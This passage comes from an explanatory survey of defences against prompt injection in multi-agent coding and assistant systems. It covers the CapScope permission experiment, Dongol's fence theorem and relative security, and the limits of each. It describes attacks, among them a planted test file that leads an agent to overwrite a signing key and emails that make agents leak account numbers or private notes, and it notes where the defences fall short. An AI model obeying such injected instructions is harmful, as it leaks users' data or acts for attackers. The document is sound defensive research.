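1. Before any agent opens a file, a language model receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling on permissions for the whole task.
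2. When the orchestrator delegates a job, it requests permissions for the agent that will do it. CapScope adds any that the agent's role normally requires, then drops everything above the ceiling.
3. Before each tool call runs, CapScope compares it with the permissions of the agent that made it. If none of them covers the call, CapScope refuses it.

CapScope stores each permission as a typed capability, outside the models' contexts. Read and Write capabilities cover a file or folder, and Exec capabilities cover commands with a given prefix. Each capability is a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is the type of action and *φ* is a test of the call's arguments. A call with arguments *a* can run if the agent holds a capability of the right type for which *φ*(*a*) is true. CapScope checks each part of a compound command separately, so permission to run the testing program pytest does not extend to a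 second command joined to it.

In CapScope's main example, a developer wants to fix failing login tests. One agent, the runner, runs the tests, and another, the patcher, edits the source code. A planted test file prints a note that leads the runner to try to replace a signing key in the source folder, which would let the attacker forge login tokens. A list of forbidden files would not catch this, because the key is in an ordinary source file. A task-specific policy shared by all the agents would also miss it, because the patcher needs to edit that folder. CapScope refuses the runner's call because only the patcher has a Write capability.

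### The 300 repair runs

Each run started with a small Python project that had one bug and a failing set of tests. An orchestrator diagnosed the bug, a runner ran the tests, a patcher edited the code, and a verifier ran the tests again. The injected text was meant to make an agent run a utility in the project or write to a project file. Either action could be normal in other maintenance work, but none of the repairs needed it.

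The researchers planted this text in five places: a README file, a file of instructions for agents, a skill file (reusable instructions for one type of job), a comment in the source code, and the test output. They compared four sets of permissions by running five tasks with every combination of place and permissions, three times each, for a total of 300 runs. All runs used the model Qwen3.5-Flash, and no human approved or refused anything.

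| Permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the injected actions looked ordinary. Tailoring the policy to the task helped somewhat, and giving each agent its own permissions helped much more, without further reducing the number of completed repairs. CapScope blocked injected actions without making the model any harder to fool. An agent attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, and CapScope blocked every attempt in 31 of those 34.

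All three attacks that succeeded under CapScope came from the file of instructions for agents. That file was also the most effective place for an injection under the shared policy, where 11 of 15 runs succeeded. Attacks through test output succeeded in 4 of 15 runs under the shared policy and never under CapScope. Bouras and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to how agents received permissions. Some grants were broader than the job required, and injected text could also influence which permissions the orchestrator requested for another agent. The ceiling limited the result in both cases, but it allowed these actions.

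Bouras and colleagues do not count wrongly blocked calls, but they explain all seven failed repairs. In two, the first prediction left out permission to edit the source code, so the patcher could not make the repair. In another two, the runner proposed the right edit but did not have permission to make it, and the orchestrator never passed the edit to a patcher. The last three runs ended with working code but ran out of time. Permissions therefore prevented a needed edit in four of the 75 runs, although a better orchestrator could have solved the problem in the second pair.

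Blocked attacks also accounted for some of the extra time. In 27 of the 34 runs with an attempted attack, an agent tried the injected action more than once, and each refusal led to another model turn. A person watching the agent could have stopped it after the first attempt.

If the runs were independent, three successes in 75 would be consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 11%. The runs were less varied than that calculation assumes, because the researchers used the same injected action in every run of a task. They also did not test attackers who adapt to CapScope and who might, for example, target the patcher, which must read source files and has permission to change them.

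### What a check on each call can miss

CapScope checks the command an agent runs, but not everything the command does. For example, pytest loads and runs code from the project, so a hostile file already in the project could run without another check. Search commands can also read files outside an agent's Read capability. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend using a sandbox as well, and they don't claim that CapScope keeps data confidential.

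The ceiling also depends on file names, which outsiders may have written. In the door-access experiment, Felendler and colleagues changed a program using only a misleading file description. Bouras and colleagues did not test hostile file names.

CapScope's agents made separate tool calls, but the same check could apply to orchestration code if the program sends every call through the host application, as in Anthropic's programmatic tool calling. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes checking the program before it runs. The agent writes its code in Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that uses a capability the agent does not have. Hostile text can still influence what the agent writes, but the resulting program has to pass the compiler's check.

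### Predicting permissions from a request

A permission ceiling is useful only if the initial prediction of what the task needs is good. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how well software can predict permissions from a task description alone. The study used 600 tasks at a fictional company, each labeled with which of 15 permissions it needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 left out a necessary permission on 11% of the 100 test tasks and granted an unnecessary one on 42%. A much smaller model, trained on the other 500 tasks, left out a necessary permission on 21% of the test tasks and granted an unnecessary one on 23%.

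Before the test, Noyan decided that a system ready for use should leave out a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both requirements. Lowering one kind of error usually raised the other. A missing permission stops the work or requires someone to approve adding it, while an extra one increases what an injected instruction could make the agent do.

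In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer broader evidence that checks based on the user's request can work. They tested their system on eight benchmarks with three families of models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14 more, while task completion fell by at most three percentage points. However, the version they tested could restore some blocked calls and repair others, so it differs from the version their formal guarantee covers.

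### Relative security

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses PlanTERS, a mathematical model of an agent that limits its own tools, to prove what such limits guarantee. As in CaMeL, before the agent reads anything untrusted, a trusted planner writes a program, called the plan, which a trusted interpreter runs. A language model handles steps such as summarizing an email, and it may obey instructions in the text it reads. A monitor allows or refuses each tool call and each read of untrusted data.

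The simplest definition of security, that an outsider learns nothing about the user's data, would be too strict. It would rule out a calendar assistant that tells people when the user is free, even if the user wants it to. Counting every injected instruction the assistant obeys as a failure would also be too strict. If an email tricks the assistant into sending the calendar, the email's author learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed.

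Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent has *relative security* if any attacker who can tell two secrets apart using the real agent could also do so using the reference agent.

Let *s₁* and *s₂* be two possible values of the user's private data, and let *u* be text that the attacker writes. *A*(*s*, *u*) is what the attacker then observes from the real agent, and *R*(*s*, *u*) is what the attacker observes from the reference agent. In simplified form, the definition requires the following for every *s₁* and *s₂*:

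```
if    A(s₁, u)  ≠ A(s₂, u)     for some text u
then  R(s₁, u′) ≠ R(s₂, u′)    for some text u′
```

The two texts can differ. In the calendar example, *u* is the trick email and *u′* is a genuine meeting request, so the assistant passes.

This freedom makes the definition weaker than it may look. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a secret once and answers only "right" or "wrong". By guessing *s₁*, the outsider can tell *s₁* from any other value. An injection that makes the agent reveal the entire secret therefore satisfies the definition, even though a "right" or "wrong" answer normally reveals very little. The injection does not satisfy Dongol's stricter version, in which the choice of *u′* cannot depend on the secrets.

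### The leaky and fenced summarizers

In Dongol's first example, Alice wants a summary of an email. The plan is to read her private account number, read the email and show her a summary. The plan doesn't involve contacting anyone, but the agent also has a tool called Fetch that opens web pages. The email leads the model to open an attacker's web page with the account number in the address. The fenced summarizer is the same agent with a monitor that removes its access to Fetch when it reads the email.

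| Step | Leaky summarizer | Fenced summarizer | Reference agent for the leaky summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the account number | Fetch is available | Fetch is available | Fetch is available |
| Read the email | Fetch stays available | The monitor revokes Fetch | Fetch stays available |
| Model reacts to the email | Calls Fetch with the account number | Tries the same call, and the monitor refuses it | Makes no such call |
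| What the attacker sees | The account number | Nothing | Nothing |

The attacker sees a different web request from the leaky summarizer for each of the two account numbers. The reference agent sends nothing, so no email could make it reveal the difference. The leaky summarizer therefore fails the test. The fenced summarizer passes even though its model obeys the email, because the call the model makes has no effect.

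### The fence theorem

Dongol calls the monitor's rule a fence, and proves that it works for far more than this one email. Suppose that the monitor revokes every tool that injected text could call, at the first untrusted read, and that no later trusted input restores any of them. The *fence theorem* states that the agent then has relative security, whatever the plan is and whatever text the model treats as an instruction. It depends on several conditions:

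- Each instruction that the model obeys produces a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so its timing cannot depend on private data or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker can see the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their exact timing or any refused call.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor.
- The run ends. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model must not keep obeying injected instructions forever.

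The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent step by step. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor blocks it without changing anything, and the reference agent waits. At every other step, the two agents do the same thing. The attacker therefore sees the same messages from both. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result.

Real models may not meet the condition on timing. Many of CapScope's agents retried a blocked action, which suggests that a refusal can affect what a model does next. A fence would also block the repeated calls, but the theorem does not cover a model that uses refusals to decide when to obey.

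The fence also has to be in place by the time the first untrusted text arrives. If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then revokes the sending tool, an injected call can send the secret before the fence takes effect. Moving the fence to just after the email protects that secret, but the model could still send private data left in memory from an earlier session.

An agent that handles one request after another eventually needs its tools back. Restoring them while the old email is still in the model's context is unsafe, because the model may then obey it. Dongol proves that restoring them is safe at the start of a truly fresh session. If the agent saves notes from an untrusted page and loads them into its next session, the monitor has to treat those notes as untrusted too.

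### Approving a tool or an exact call

User approval lets an agent use a tool even after it has read untrusted text. Dongol compares two ways of granting this approval. In both, an assistant reads an email, the user approves a reply, and the plan sends the reply. The assistant's memory also contains private data that the plan never sends.

If the user's approval covers the sending tool, it permits the next message, whatever that message contains. The model can then obey the email and send the private data to the attacker. This uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply the user wanted to send.

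If the approval covers the exact call, an injected call can send only the reply the user has already seen. A small leak remains if the private data happens to be identical to the approved reply. An injected call to send that data then succeeds, and an attacker who can measure timing can tell that the reply went out one step early.

A standing permission for `notify_manager` in a workflow is even broader than the first kind of approval, because it covers any number of calls. Approving one notification with a particular list of names and totals would be much safer, as long as the user reads the list.

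### Injected programs

The fence theorem assumes that an injected instruction produces one call, but a model could obey by running an entire program. An appendix to the PlanTERS paper covers this case. The injected program works on a copy of the plan's variables, and the guarantee depends on what happens to the program's changes to that copy when it ends.

In Dongol's example, the plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the text of the email back to its author. A fence revokes Fetch, but the agent keeps its sending tool because the plan needs it. The injected program replaces the stored text of the email with the secret, without making any calls. The plan then sends the secret to the attacker, unless the system discards the change, in which case the plan sends back the original email.

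Dongol proves that discarding these writes gives relative security for every plan, even when one injected program starts another. The monitor must also refuse every tool call and every outside read that an injected program could make. Outside reads can leak the secret because a program could choose which of two web pages to open based on it, and an attacker who runs both pages would see which one it opened.

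If the expense program passed the hotel's note to `eval`, the injected code could share the program's variables and change the totals before line 12 sends them to the manager. A container around the whole program would not prevent this, because the injected code and the totals would be in the same container. To meet Dongol's condition, the system would have to run the note's code separately on a copy of the data, block its calls and reads, and discard its changes.

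### Corrupted answers in the dual-LLM pattern

With two models, as in CaMeL, an injection cannot add a tool call to the plan, but it can corrupt an answer from the quarantined model that the plan uses. In Dongol's example, the plan passes the user's private notes and an outsider's email to the quarantined model to draft a reply. A hostile email makes the model copy the notes into the reply, which the plan then sends.

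Labels like CaMeL's stop this leak because the answer inherits the notes' private label, so the monitor blocks it. But the monitor also blocks every reply that leaks nothing, because the quarantined model had access to the notes when it wrote those too. If the reply doesn't require the notes, it would be better to leave them out of the request so that the model can't leak them.

Labels that follow only the data can also miss information revealed by which branch the plan takes. For example, a corrupted answer can make the plan send 1 or 0 depending on the notes, which reveals something about them even though both numbers are public. Dongol does not model CaMeL's strict mode, which is meant for this problem.

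### What the proofs leave out

Relative security only covers information leaks, so it doesn't rule out hijacking that reveals nothing. For instance, an injection could make an assistant send the same calendar twice without violating relative security. A stray notification from the expense program could also be allowed if it told the attacker nothing.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) addresses this with a second property, relative integrity. Anything the agent does under an attacker's influence must be something the reference agent could also do, given the same trusted inputs and some other untrusted text. If the user wants to pay an invoice, an injected instruction that adds a second payment violates this property, because the reference agent pays only once. The property still allows an injected instruction to change the payee, because the reference agent would also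 pay the attacker if the invoice named them as the payee.

Dongol proves that a fence also provides relative integrity, but neither property rules out value corruption. If the hotel's note contains a false approval number, the reference agent skips the expense too. By this standard, the weakness is in the plan, which trusts a number the hotel wrote, so the company has to fix the plan.

The same work describes a support desk whose quarantined model decides whether an email contains a customer's credentials. An attacker can write an email that makes the model accept anyone, and so obtain any customer's order details. The agent passes both tests when Dongol applies them separately, because an email with the right credentials would produce the same reply. It violates a third property, which considers leaks and actions together. The fix is to have the model only extract the credentials and ordinary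 code compare them with the record.

PlanTERS also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, since they have no fixed plan to give the reference agent. This rules out CapScope's agents. It also rules out an agent that reads the output of its first program and then writes a second, although the proofs could apply to each program separately if no untrusted text carried over.

Multi-agent systems are outside the model as well, so the theorem does not cover text passed between an orchestrator and its subagents. It also does not cover a tool whose reply depends on the query, such as a search engine run by the attacker, who could read private data in the query and choose the reply accordingly. In PlanTERS, a tool call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, and outside text arrives through separate reads. This is a substantial limit because many orchestration programs use the reply to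 one call to decide on the next.

### A theorem compared with 300 runs

The fence theorem covers every possible wording of an attack, which no experiment could test, but only for a simplified agent that meets all the theorem's conditions. CapScope's experiment used working software and a real model, though only on a few small projects and against an attacker who did not adapt.

CapScope also guarantees that, if its software works correctly, every action it allows falls within permissions set before the agents read any untrusted text. This guarantee held even in the three successful attacks, because those permissions covered the injected actions. Dongol's theorem is stronger in this respect, since it concerns what an attacker can learn and not just whether the agent had permission.

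The difference is clearest for the patcher. It has to read a source file before editing it, and the file may contain an outsider's comment. A strict fence would revoke the patcher's Write capability as soon as it opened the file, making the repair impossible. CapScope lets the patcher keep that capability, even though a hostile comment might cause the patcher to misuse it.

### When the task needs a revoked tool

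Relative security does not detect this loss of usefulness, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same tools. As Dongol points out, a monitor that refuses every call would satisfy relative security. Checking whether the agent can still do its work therefore requires a separate test.

In one of Dongol's models of real attacks, an agent reads public reports about a software project and is tricked into publishing private data. Revoking the tool that proposes code changes stops the leak. But if the user wanted the agent to fix the reported problems, the agent can no longer submit the fixes. A fence that revokes payments after the agent reads a bill blocks the legitimate payment as well as an injected one.

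Narrower limits can preserve more of the task. The monitor could allow payments only to companies on the user's list, which would stop payments to a stranger but not a second payment to a listed company. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes temporary permissions for coding agents. A contract states which extra permissions an agent may request and what ends each one, such as a passing test. This design refused all ten attempts to use a permission after its subtask had ended, while an otherwise identical system that never revoked permissions allowed all ten. Both completed the same share of tasks. Hostile text can still lead the agent to misuse a permission during the subtask, and somebody has to write the contract.

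Restrictions can make agents less successful and more expensive to run, even if most tasks remain possible. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under a strict company policy that limited network access, writable files and administrator rights. The policy made seven of 89 tasks impossible. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. The agents often kept working until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. They learned of the restrictions only through errors, so clearer refusals might reduce some of these problems.

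Orchestration code can avoid part of the problem by controlling when a model reads the untrusted text. In the expense program, no model reads the hotel's note while the loop runs. If the program also handles the note only as data, line 12 can send the notification before any injected instruction reaches a model. The company could then revoke `notify_manager` just before line 13 returns its output. The drawback is that, for the finance assistant's next request, the agent would have to start a new session without the note before it could send the reminders.
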